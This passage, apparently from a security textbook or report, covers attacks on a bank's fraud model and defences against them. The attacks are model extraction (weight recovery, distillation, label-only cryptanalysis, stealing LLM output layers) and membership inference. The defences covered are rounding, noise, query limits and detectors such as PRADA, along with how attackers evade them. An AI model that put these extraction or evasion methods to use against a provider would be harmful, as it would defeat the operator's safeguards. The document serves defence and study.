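The bank should therefore keep data from the period of the alarm out of retraining until someone has explained the change. It shouldn't treat the lack of a dispute as proof of honesty for new or closely linked accounts. When the team retrains, it should compare the old and new models on a fixed set of past frauds as well as on recent payments, and look for any group of payments that the new model scores as less risky than the old one did. Someone must then approve the new model, as they did the original.

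## What predictions reveal about the model and its training data

A caller who receives exact probabilities from a logistic regression can work out its weights with school algebra. If the model has two features, three inputs are enough, provided they don't lie on a single line.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability returned | Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 |
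| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

Taking the log-odds of a prediction undoes the last step of the model's calculation and recovers the logit, $z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. At (0, 0) the features contribute nothing, so the logit there, −2, equals $b$. Raising $x_1$ to 1 adds 1 to the logit, and raising $x_2$ to 1 adds 2, so the weights are 1 and 2. The caller can then compute the model's output for any input without querying the model.

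The bank's fraud model has 30 weights and a bias, so an attacker can recover it with 31 queries. Any 31 payments will work as long as each gives an equation that doesn't follow from the others, so the attacker doesn't need inputs of zeros and ones, which the schema would reject. The bank answers 31 queries in under three seconds. The attacker needs the same number of queries whether the bank trained the model on a thousand payments or a hundred million, because there are still only 31 numbers to solve for.

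A partner shop couldn't write down the equation for a prediction, because the bank fills in some features that the shop doesn't know, such as the age of the account. But a criminal who opens accounts at the bank and pays with the cards would know most of those values.

### Attacks on commercial services

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried to copy models through the paid prediction services of Amazon and BigML. They had trained the original models in their own accounts. An Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits had 64 features and ten classes, which makes 650 unknowns. They copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for about 7 cents. A model trained on census data took 1,485 queries, because Amazon sorted each numeric feature into bins before applying the weights, and the attackers first had to find the edges of the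 bins. They changed one value at a time until the probability jumped. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

Decision trees need another method, since a tree sends each input down a series of yes-or-no splits to a "leaf" and returns the score stored there. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf. They varied one feature until the score changed, which located a split, and repeated this until they had mapped the whole tree. Mapping a BigML tree for credit risk with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries. Leaving some features blank reduced this to 1,150, because BigML answered incomplete inputs with the score from partway down the tree. On a larger tree for tax data, leaving features blank reduced the number from 101,057 to 29,609. A schema that rejects incomplete requests would have removed this shortcut.

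Extracting a model takes more queries when it returns only the predicted class. The next table gives the average number of queries Tramèr and colleagues needed to extract three kinds of model in tests on their own computers.

| Model | With probabilities | Agreement | With classes only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
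| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.2% |

The largest request count in the table is about 11 percent of the bank's daily traffic. Hiding the probabilities meant the attacks needed 20 to 100 times as many requests, but this helps only if something else stops a caller from sending 100,000 requests.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be judged by its accuracy, which is how often it is right, or by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including the wrong answers. Suppose the bank's model misses 200 of 1,000 frauds, and a copy also misses 200, with no overlap between the two sets. The two are equally accurate on fraud, but they disagree on 400 cases. The copy would suit someone who wants a free fraud detector, but not a thief looking for payments that the bank will let through, because the bank's model catches every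 fraud that the copy misses.

A copy can also have high fidelity without reproducing any of the model's flags. The bank's model flags 10,790 of a million payments, so a copy that never flags anything agrees with it 98.9 percent of the time. If an extraction test reports 99 percent fidelity, a reviewer should ask for the figure on flagged payments alone.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, measured both the accuracy and the fidelity of copies made by distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. Attackers can do this without knowing how the original works inside, and the distillation campaigns of 2026 used the same technique against language models. The original was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attackers had 1.3 million public photographs and submitted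 a tenth of them to the classifier. Their copy put the right class among its top five guesses for 84.8 percent of test images, compared with 83.5 percent for the same network trained on the photographs' public labels. Using the original's answers therefore added only 1.3 percentage points, and the rest of the copy's accuracy came from the attackers' own photographs and training.

Attackers also need fewer queries when they have data of their own. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs used in many of the detector tests, 250 queries produced a copy with 88 percent accuracy when the attackers could also learn from the rest of the 50,000 training pictures without labels. Without those extra pictures, 4,000 queries produced a copy with 86.5 percent accuracy. Payment records are harder to collect than photographs, so an outsider might need many more queries against the bank than these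 results suggest, while an insider at another bank, with access to such records, might need few.

Distillation rarely gives an exact copy. To find how close a copy could get under the best conditions for an attacker, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained classifiers of clothing pictures on the same data with the same settings. The models agreed on 93.4 percent of test images. Fixing the random starting weights and the order of the training data raised this only to 93.7 percent, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. On random noise, agreement was around 60 percent. The limit on test images applies to one dataset, on which the models were about 90 percent accurate, and it would be higher for an easier task.

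Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use a model's explanations, declines to rank methods of extracting a copy of a model across papers, because the papers differ in how precise the model's answers are, what extra data the attacker has and what type of copy is made. It recommends plotting fidelity, or how closely the copy matches the original, against the number of queries. It also recommends testing on inputs spread evenly over all those the model accepts, since ordinary test data may never reach some branches of a decision tree.

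### Explanations as extra answers

Some services return reasons along with a decision, and those reasons can help an attacker. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "this payment would have passed at £240". The caller then knows almost exactly where the model's decision changes, which would otherwise take a series of queries to find.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, would resist extraction better than single models. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes an attack that uses counterfactuals to make exact copies of random forests. On COMPAS, a table of criminal-justice records, the copies' predictions matched the originals' 100 percent of the time, both on test records and on evenly spread inputs.

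Other explanations score how much each feature contributed to the answer. They often describe a numeric feature by a range, such as "amount between £50 and £200", and an operator could withhold the edges of the ranges. *Cutpurse* (2026) tests this defence on tabular models. On two purely categorical datasets, the defence barely weakened an earlier attack called Autolycus, because categories have no useful edges to hide. A fraud model has both numeric and categorical features, so a reviewer would want the defence tested on the bank's own data. The reviewer should also check who receives the explanations, since a cardholder may deserve a reason for a blocked payment, but a partner shop may not need one for every query.

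### Recovering a neural network's weights

Cryptographers have worked on copying neural networks without any training. Their attacks exploit the ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron that uses it is either on or off, and the network's output changes slope where a neuron switches.

A network with a single hidden neuron might compute $f(x) = 3\max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2 - 4)$. Along the line $x_2 = 0$, the output stays at zero until $x_1$ reaches 2 and then rises by 6 per unit of $x_1$. Past that point, it also rises by 3 per unit of $x_2$. An attacker who measures these slopes learns that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, and the position of the bend gives the bias relative to the weights. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 2 and 1 or 4 and 2, but this doesn't matter, because doubling the weights and bias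 while halving the factor of 3 leaves every output unchanged.

Jagielski and colleagues copied networks with one hidden layer by querying them. After about 150,000 queries, their copy of a 12,500-parameter network agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. A 100,000-parameter network took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on two images. The attack needed raw logits with 64-bit precision because it measured slopes from tiny changes in the output. Rounding the outputs or returning only the predicted class stops this version of the attack.

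Later attacks work even when the service returns only a class. The attacker looks for inputs where the predicted class changes, for example from "dog" to "cat". These points form a surface of flat pieces, which bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker follows the surface to find many bends that come from the same neuron, then uses them to solve for its weights, up to an unknown scaling factor. A further test shows which side of the bend the neuron is active on. The attacker then uses the recovered first layer to work out the second, and so on.

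In 2024, Chen and colleagues published a label-only attack that could handle no more than four hidden neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, applies another label-only attack to a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. This attack runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size, while the earlier attack's work grew exponentially.

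Carlini and colleagues reached that number of parameters by attacking each layer on the assumption that they had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly. To save time, they took some slopes directly from the network, which an outsider couldn't do. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights took about 16 hours and finding the on and off sides took 8.5 hours. Those times exclude sorting the bends by neuron, which they estimated would take weeks with the simplest method. Some weights in the deeper layers required millions of bends. The network classified only 52 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

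Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) later showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a neuron that is always on can block the attack, because it never produces a bend. Finding an input that turns such a neuron off takes exponentially more queries as the network gets deeper, but they found a way to infer the missing weights from the next layer. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting step by several orders of magnitude and extends the method to LeNet-5, a small image network.

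*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) presents the first complete attack that copies trained networks using only the labels they return. The copied networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and were trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 random-noise inputs, which doesn't show how well they agree on actual pictures. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, that the network consists only of fully connected ReLU layers, and that the service computes with high precision and accepts any list of real numbers as an input.

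The bank's service does not meet the last assumption, because it accepts only whole pence for amounts and listed codes for currencies. At present, a reviewer has more reason to worry about an attacker distilling a neural network, which requires none of these conditions, than about one copying its weights exactly.

Attackers can also recover some of a large language model's weights from its outputs. In its last step, the model multiplies an internal vector of, say, 1,024 numbers by a matrix to get a logit for each of the roughly 50,000 word fragments it can output. Every list of 50,000 logits is therefore a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns. An attacker who collects a few thousand lists can count the patterns, which gives the size of the internal vector, and can reconstruct the matrix up to a change of coordinates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues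 (2024) did this to two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the few most likely fragments of text, but it also let callers raise the score of any fragment. The researchers raised each one in turn until it appeared. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after hearing of the attack. The obvious fix is to stop callers from combining adjusted scores with visible probabilities, but the researchers also found slower attacks that don't need the probabilities. They recovered only the last layer, a small part of the model that wasn't enough to run a copy. Each of the two features looked harmless alone, so a reviewer who checked them separately would probably have passed both.

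### What a copy is good for

The simplest use of a copied model is to avoid fees. In 2016, Google charged at least $0.50 for 1,000 predictions, and Tramèr and colleagues calculated that copying a typical two-class logistic regression would cost less than ten cents. Any customer planning more than a few dozen predictions would have saved money by stealing the model. Copying also hurts a provider that charges little for training and expects to recover the expense from later queries.

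A thief can also use a copy to test disguised payments offline. RAND's *Model Extraction* calls such copies "training ranges". When Jagielski and colleagues made adversarial examples on their recovered networks, every one also fooled the original. Tramèr and colleagues mention work by Papernot and others in which even a copy that agreed with its target only about 80 percent of the time produced adversarial examples that often worked on the target. A 93 percent limit on fidelity therefore gives the bank little protection against such attacks.

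The third use is to study the training data. Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, compute their answers by comparing the input with stored training examples. Tramèr and colleagues solved for those examples along with the weights and recovered recognisable images of individual handwritten digits. The nearest-neighbour detectors described earlier also store a vector for every training example, so letting callers see their scores may carry the same risk.

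Model inversion works on ordinary classifiers. The attacker searches for the input to which the model gives the highest probability for a chosen class. In a face-recognition model, each class is a person, so the search can produce a recognisable face. An earlier team that relied on queries alone needed about 20,600 per face, or some 800,000 for the 40 people in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then ran all the searches on the copy and got equally good pictures. The method recovers something typical of a class, so on the fraud model it would produce a typical fraud. That would interest a thief, but it wouldn't expose any cardholder.

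### Was this record in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Membership in a sensitive training set can reveal private information. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set has learned that person's diagnosis.

Models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on, so the earliest attacks treated high confidence as a sign of membership in the training data. This method can mistake easy cases for members. For example, a £3 coffee at the cardholder's usual café gets a confident prediction whether or not the model was trained on it.

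The likelihood-ratio test corrects for this by asking how the model would treat this particular record in each case. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*:

1. Collect data similar to the target's training data and train many "shadow" models, half of them with the record and half without.
2. Note the log-odds that each shadow model gives to the record's correct class, and fit one bell curve to each half.
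3. Query the target model once with the record and compute its log-odds $z$.
4. Divide the height of the "with" curve at $z$ by the height of the "without" curve:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose the shadow models trained with an odd payment give it average log-odds of 4, those trained without it give it 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the payment a probability of 0.989, the log-odds are 4.5 and $\Lambda$ is about 20, which means that this output is about 20 times as likely if the payment was in the training data as if it wasn't. For the coffee, both averages might be 4.5, so the ratio would be 1 and the attacker would learn nothing about whether it was in the training data. The attacker has to train the shadow models but sends the target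 only one query per record.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a membership inference attack. Suppose an attack identifies 1 percent of members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. On an equal mix of members and non-members, it is right 50.25 percent of the time, barely better than chance, yet it exposes 10,000 people in a training set of a million. The false-alarm rate also has to be very low, because most candidates aren't members. If an attacker tests 10,000 people of whom 100 are members, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent wrongly flags 990 people as members.

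Researchers therefore report the share of members identified at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent or lower. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the likelihood-ratio test identified 8.4 percent of members on CIFAR-10. Among the same 10,000 people, that would give about eight correct identifications and ten false ones. On CIFAR-100, where the model had fewer examples of each class, the test identified 27.6 percent of members.

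Larger training sets make the attack harder. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained their own language models, with up to a billion parameters, so that they could run strong attacks. The attacks did better than guessing, but in realistic settings their AUROC stayed below 0.7. A logistic regression with 31 parameters, trained on a million payments, should leak even less, because one payment hardly changes any parameter. The risk would be greater if the bank replaced that model with a large neural network and trained it for many rounds on a few thousand confirmed frauds.

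### Rounding the answers

The standard remedy for all these attacks is to give less detailed answers. Marshall and colleagues recommend rounding, but its effect depends on the probability. With rounding to two decimal places, a reported 0.50 means the true value is between 0.495 and 0.505, so the log-odds are between −0.02 and 0.02. A reported 0.99 covers 0.985 to 0.995, or log-odds from 4.18 to 5.29. The exact log-odds of 0.99 are 4.60, so an attacker who uses that value could be wrong by up to 0.7. Anything from 0.995 upwards becomes 1.00, for which the log-odds are infinite.

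The fraud model gives most payments a probability near 0.001, which rounds to 0.00, so a caller can learn almost nothing about the weights from ordinary traffic. An attacker who chooses the inputs can learn more by sending suspicious-looking payments with probabilities near 0.5, where rounding removes the least information.

More queries reduce the effect of the remaining rounding error. They have to use different payments, because sending the same payment again gets the same rounded answer. The answers for different payments are rounded up or down by different amounts, so the errors partly cancel. Near 0.5, the typical error in the log-odds is about 0.012 per answer. Sending 100 times as many queries reduces its effect about tenfold, which for the bank means 3,100 queries instead of 31.

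A careful attacker can recover precise values from rounded probabilities with far fewer queries. If one payment has a reported probability of 0.40 and another has 0.60, the reported value changes from 0.49 to 0.50 somewhere between them, at the point where the unrounded probability is 0.495. The attacker can find that point by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the distance between the two payments. Repeating this for 31 pairs takes fewer than 400 queries and leaves an error of about 0.001 in each log-odds value. The search requires inputs that can be varied finely, so it works for amounts but not for currency codes.

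In the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the extraction of logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than attacks that used only the predicted class. Rounding protected most of the classification trees tested better. Three or four places were enough to seriously hinder their extraction, because the attacker cannot tell apart two leaves with the same rounded score.

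Membership inference also works on rounded predictions. In the example of the odd payment, the attacker would see 0.99 instead of 0.989. The attacker can then compare how often each group of shadow models gives an answer that rounds to 0.99. The ratio is about 24, so the evidence for membership is as strong as before.

Rounding has little effect on honest callers if the bank makes its own decisions using the unrounded probabilities. But a shop that applies the 0.02 threshold to rounded probabilities will also stop payments with unrounded probabilities from 0.015 to 0.02.

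### Returning only the decision

A service that returns only "accept" or "confirm" reveals at most one bit per query, but an attacker can still search for the point where the answer changes. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-feature model from the start of this section changes its decision where $-2 + x_1 + 2x_2 = 0$. The attacker finds the change at $x_1 = 2$ along the first axis and at $x_2 = 1$ along the second. Those two points determine the line, and therefore every decision the model makes. The probabilities stay hidden, because doubling all three coefficients would change them without moving the line, but an attacker who only wants to know which inputs will be accepted doesn't need them.

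At ten queries per axis, the search method takes about 20 queries, compared with three for solving the equations. The actual increase was larger for two-class models, where the search method needed 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations, although an approximate copy needed only 827.

Hiding part of the output protected image classifiers even less. Jagielski and colleagues repeated the attack on the Instagram-trained model with only the five highest of the 1,000 probabilities visible. The copy was 85.0 percent accurate, slightly better than the copy made with all the probabilities visible.

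Returning only labels does not stop membership inference. An attacker can alter a record slightly in many ways and use how often the label stays the same in place of the missing confidence score. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, found that this worked about as well as attacks with access to confidence scores. It takes many queries per record, so a query limit would hinder it more than it would hinder the likelihood-ratio test.

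How much withholding the number affects honest callers depends on how they use it. A shop that only decides whether to ship an order loses nothing, but one that sends its riskiest orders to a person for checking can no longer tell which those are. As a compromise, the bank could return three or four risk bands, though each extra boundary gives an attacker another one to search for.

### Adding deliberate errors

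An operator can also add random noise to the probabilities. If the noise is new each time, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the results. Averaging 100 responses reduces noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.005. The operator can prevent this by deriving the noise from the input, so that the same payment always gets the same error, but the attacker can still average over many slightly different payments.

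The same noise would badly mislead the bank's partner shops, because an honest payment with a true probability of 0.001 would be reported above the threshold of 0.02 about 35 percent of the time. The bank could avoid that by adding noise to the log-odds and limiting it so that no payment crosses the threshold. If this noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, a true probability of 0.010 would typically be reported as between 0.006 and 0.016. Shops could still follow the decision but would often rank payments by risk incorrectly. An attacker could average out this noise too, or ignore the probabilities and search for the threshold.

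More elaborate schemes alter predictions in whatever way will most mislead someone training a copy. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) proposes one and reports that it multiplied an attacker's error rate by up to 85 with minimal harm to honest users. That is the best case, and an error rate that starts near zero can grow many times over and still be small. An attacker who suspects such a scheme can keep only the top class from each prediction. If the operator has left that class unchanged for the sake of honest users, the attacker can still carry out an ordinary label-only attack.

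Less detailed answers still help, because they raise the number of queries needed to steal the model from 31, which is too few for a quota to catch, to hundreds or thousands. A quota can catch thousands. The bank should run the extraction itself, using the same answers partner shops receive, and plot the copy's agreement on flagged payments against the number of queries. If the curve reaches 90 percent at 2,000 queries, a quota of 5,000 a day would not stop an attacker from making a copy that good.

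### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single training record, whatever form the answers take. A training algorithm $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record hardly changes the chance of producing any particular model. A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. For neural networks, engineers usually achieve this by capping how far each record can move the weights in a training step, then adding random noise to the sum of the records' contributions.

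The definition of differential privacy limits membership inference. If the false-alarm rate is $f$, no attack can identify more than a fraction $e^{\varepsilon}f + \delta$ of the members. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and with a negligible $\delta$, the limit is 0.27 percent of members for $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 2 percent for $\varepsilon = 3$. For $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula gives 298 percent, so it sets no limit. Actual attacks usually identify fewer members than the limit allows, but a reviewer learns little from the label "differentially private" without the value of $\varepsilon$.

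The reviewer should also ask what counts as a record. If a record is one payment and a customer made 50, the guarantee for that customer weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $50\varepsilon$. To keep it at $\varepsilon$ for each customer, the bank would need to cap each customer's influence and add more noise. Noise reduces accuracy, usually most for rare cases, which in a fraud model are the fraudulent payments.

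Differential privacy does not stop an attacker from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of a training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. It is perfectly private because no record affects the result, but an attacker can still recover all the weights by solving the equations. Likewise, if the bank trained its fraud classifier with $\varepsilon = 1$ and returned exact probabilities, 31 queries would still be enough to copy it.

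## Who can query the model, and how fast

An attacker needs 31 answers to solve for 31 unknowns, so the bank can also protect its model by controlling who gets answers and how many. RAND rates model extraction as relatively easy when a service has no access controls or query limits. These controls have to cover every route by which a score leaves the bank, including those that are easy to forget.

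### Routes to an answer

The fraud model has at least six.

| Route | Identity the bank checks | What it should record | How it revokes access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: paying with a card | The card and its holder | Card, payment, decision | Blocks the card |
| Partner shop | The shop's key | Key, input, answer sent, model version | Cancels the key |
| Reseller, such as a processor serving many small shops | The reseller's key | Key, plus an identifier for the shop behind it | Has the reseller drop the shop, or cancels the key for all of them |
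| Internal service | The program's own credential | Which program asked, and for what task | Replaces the credential |
| Batch job | The person or scheduler that starts it | Who started it, number of rows, where the results went | Removes the permission and deletes the result files |
| Logs that store scores | The reader's staff account | Who searched or exported, and how many rows | Removes read permission, though exported copies remain |

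A thief who pays with a stolen card learns only whether the bank asks for confirmation. Each answer takes a payment attempt, and the bank will block the card after a few unusual attempts, so copying a model this way is slow.

A bank can't tell a reseller's customers apart if their requests all arrive under one key. If a processor forwards requests from 400 small shops this way and one shop is collecting the model's answers, the bank sees only heavy traffic from the processor. Cancelling the key would also cut off the 399 honest shops. The contract should therefore require the processor to send a fixed identifier for each shop, and the bank should apply its limits to each identifier.

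Logs are probably the worst route. Each entry pairs an input with its score. A day's log holds a million entries, and 31 of them are enough to recover the weights. Rounding the scores sent to shops doesn't help if every engineer can search the exact scores in the log. The bank needs exact scores to test for drift, but it can keep them in a separate store that few people can read.

Language-model companies have a similar problem outside their own systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), developers have bought logs of legitimate users' conversations with other companies' models. Query limits can't stop this, because the users made those queries for legitimate purposes.

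The team can find forgotten routes by counting predictions inside the model server and comparing the total with the records of each route. If the server computed 1,000,000 predictions yesterday and the records show only 985,000, the other 15,000 came from unrecorded requests. A forgotten test system or an intruder could have made them. The count won't reveal anyone who reads old scores, so the team also has to trace where the software stores them.

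The reviewer should also test revocation by cancelling a test key and measuring how long the answers keep coming. Many systems exchange a caller's key for a temporary pass and don't check the key again until the pass expires. If a pass lasts an hour and the service allows ten requests a second, a caller whose key the bank has just cancelled can still collect up to 36,000 answers.

### Token buckets, quotas and lifetime budgets

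A common way to limit speed is the token bucket. Each caller has a bucket that holds up to $B$ tokens, and the software adds $r$ tokens a second until the bucket is full. Every request uses up one token, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. If the bucket held $k$ tokens after the last request and $\Delta t$ seconds have passed, it now holds

$$\min(B,\; k + r\,\Delta t)$$

A caller who starts with a full bucket can therefore get at most $B + rT$ answers in $T$ seconds. If the bank sets $B$ at 20 and adds one token every ten seconds, a shop can send 20 orders at once after a quiet hour. An attacker can also send 20 queries at once and the other 11 over the next 110 seconds, getting all 31 answers in under two minutes.

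Per-second limits mainly protect the server from overload. A monthly quota caps the total but resets each month, while a lifetime budget never resets. The table compares the most answers one caller could get under each limit.

| Limit | First minute | First day | First 30 days | First year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket: 20, plus one every ten seconds | 26 | 8,660 | 259,220 | 3,153,620 |
| Quota of 30,000 a month | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 360,000 |
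| Lifetime budget of 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first-minute figures for the quota and the budget assume the server can answer that many queries in a minute, so in practice an operator would combine either the quota or the budget with a token bucket.

To limit extraction, a query budget has to cover the account's lifetime, because the model's weights don't change at the end of the month. If the bank retrains the model, the attacker has to start again, so the budget could reasonably restart too. But a shop with 200 payments a day would use up a budget of 10,000 answers in 50 days, so lifetime budgets suit trial accounts better than long-standing partners.

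For partners, the bank could count only the queries that aren't followed by a payment. An honest shop queries the model about an order shortly before charging for it, so the bank can match nearly every query to a payment. An attacker who invents inputs would have to make a payment for each one or leave it unmatched. But some honest orders are never charged. If 1 percent aren't, a shop with 200 orders a day will have about 730 unmatched queries a year, and a limit high enough to allow those would also allow an attacker many invented queries.

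All these limits apply to an identity, and an attacker may have several. At 1,000 answers a day, one account takes 1,000 days to collect a million answers, while 1,000 accounts take one day. For $N$ answers from $A$ accounts with a daily limit of $q$ each, the time in days is

$$t = \frac{N}{A\,q}$$

If a new account costs £1, the attacker can have the million answers tomorrow for £1,000 plus any fees. Halving the daily limit raises the price to £2,000, while tightening sign-up checks so that a false identity costs £50 raises it to £50,000. The protection a limit gives therefore depends on the cost of a new identity. A stolen key also counts as an identity, and it may cost less than getting through the bank's sign-up process.

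### Limits against thousands of accounts

In 2026, providers of large language models published figures that show what happens when identities are cheap. They accused competitors of distillation.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working notes a model writes before its answer. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives OpenAI's counts for the two busiest days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives a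 third set of figures, from a September report by Anthropic.

| Alleged activity | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax against Claude, period not stated | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot against Claude, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | about 4,000 | about 4 |

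A limit of 1,000 requests a day would not have slowed the average account in any of these rows. In the ten-day case, accounts averaged between five and six requests a day, so a limit low enough to slow them would also have shut out ordinary users. Some accounts were busier than these averages. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million of the February exchanges to Moonshot and says they came through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. Some of those accounts may well have run into a limit.

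Banning accounts achieves little for the same reason. Anthropic describes resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account it bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

These accounts come from the accusers, and outsiders have verified little of them. Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but its post includes none of the underlying records. Johnson notes that OpenAI gives no technical evidence linking the core of the July activity to Moonshot. OpenAI also says it doesn't know whether all of the activity was related. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, describes the 16 million interactions as ones Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts", and the offence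 as a breach of contract.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in their advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies and claims that the Chinese government was probably aware of their campaigns. At least one detail can't be right, because the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of September 2025. The mistake doesn't refute the main charge, but it is a reason not to treat the advisory as independent confirmation of every detail.

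China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot had already denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Some American researchers also think the alarm is overdone. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry-standard technique and describes using closed models for it as a long-standing grey area.

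The number of accounts matters more for judging a query limit than who ran them. A provider can count accounts and requests fairly reliably from its own records, but whether every one of those accounts belonged to a distiller is less certain.

The advisory is more useful on routes to the model. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies used the providers' own interfaces, cloud platforms and resellers that hide information about the user, and their software switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. If an operator counts requests separately on each route, an attacker gets a separate allowance on each one. The agencies recommend that providers watch for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and single accounts with the traffic of a large company. At the bank, the equivalent would be a shop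 that makes 200 sales but 5,000 queries a day, or one that uses its whole quota on its first morning. Both checks are easy to run, but neither would have caught an account that sent four requests.

### Detectors that examine the queries

Researchers have also tried to recognise extraction from the queries themselves. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known detector in *PRADA*. It examines one caller at a time:

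1. Take each new query $x_i$ and compare it with a stored selection of the caller's earlier queries that the model put in the same class.
2. Record the distance to the nearest of them, $d_i = \min_j \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$.
3. Once there are more than 100 distances, leave out the extreme ones and compute the Shapiro-Wilk statistic $W$, which is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve.
4. Raise an alarm if $W$ falls below a threshold chosen from honest traffic.

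Inputs from honest users differ in many small ways, and the distances between them tend to form a bell curve. Many extraction attacks at the time made new queries by changing old ones by a fixed step, so a large share of the distances were nearly equal. *PRADA*, which checks for this difference, detected all the earlier attacks that Juuti and colleagues tested it on, with no false alarms.

Those tests used image classifiers. The bank would probably get many false alarms, because a shop that sells a £9.99 subscription sends thousands of almost identical payments, and the distances between them don't follow a bell curve. *PRADA* also needs more than 100 distances before it runs its first test, and an attacker with exact probabilities would have finished long before then. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get past the test by adding dummy queries to make the distances fit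 a bell curve, though the attack would then need more queries.

Another approach, taken in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), is to compare a caller's inputs with normal traffic. The attack studied there copies a specialised image classifier by sending it ordinary photographs from other sources, such as general web pictures sent to a bird-species classifier. These are real photographs, so there are no fixed steps between them to detect. But they differ from what honest callers send, so Atli and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell the two apart, in effect an OOD detector that classifies callers instead of single inputs. They also concluded that an attacker with more realistic data could still copy complex models and evade the known defences.

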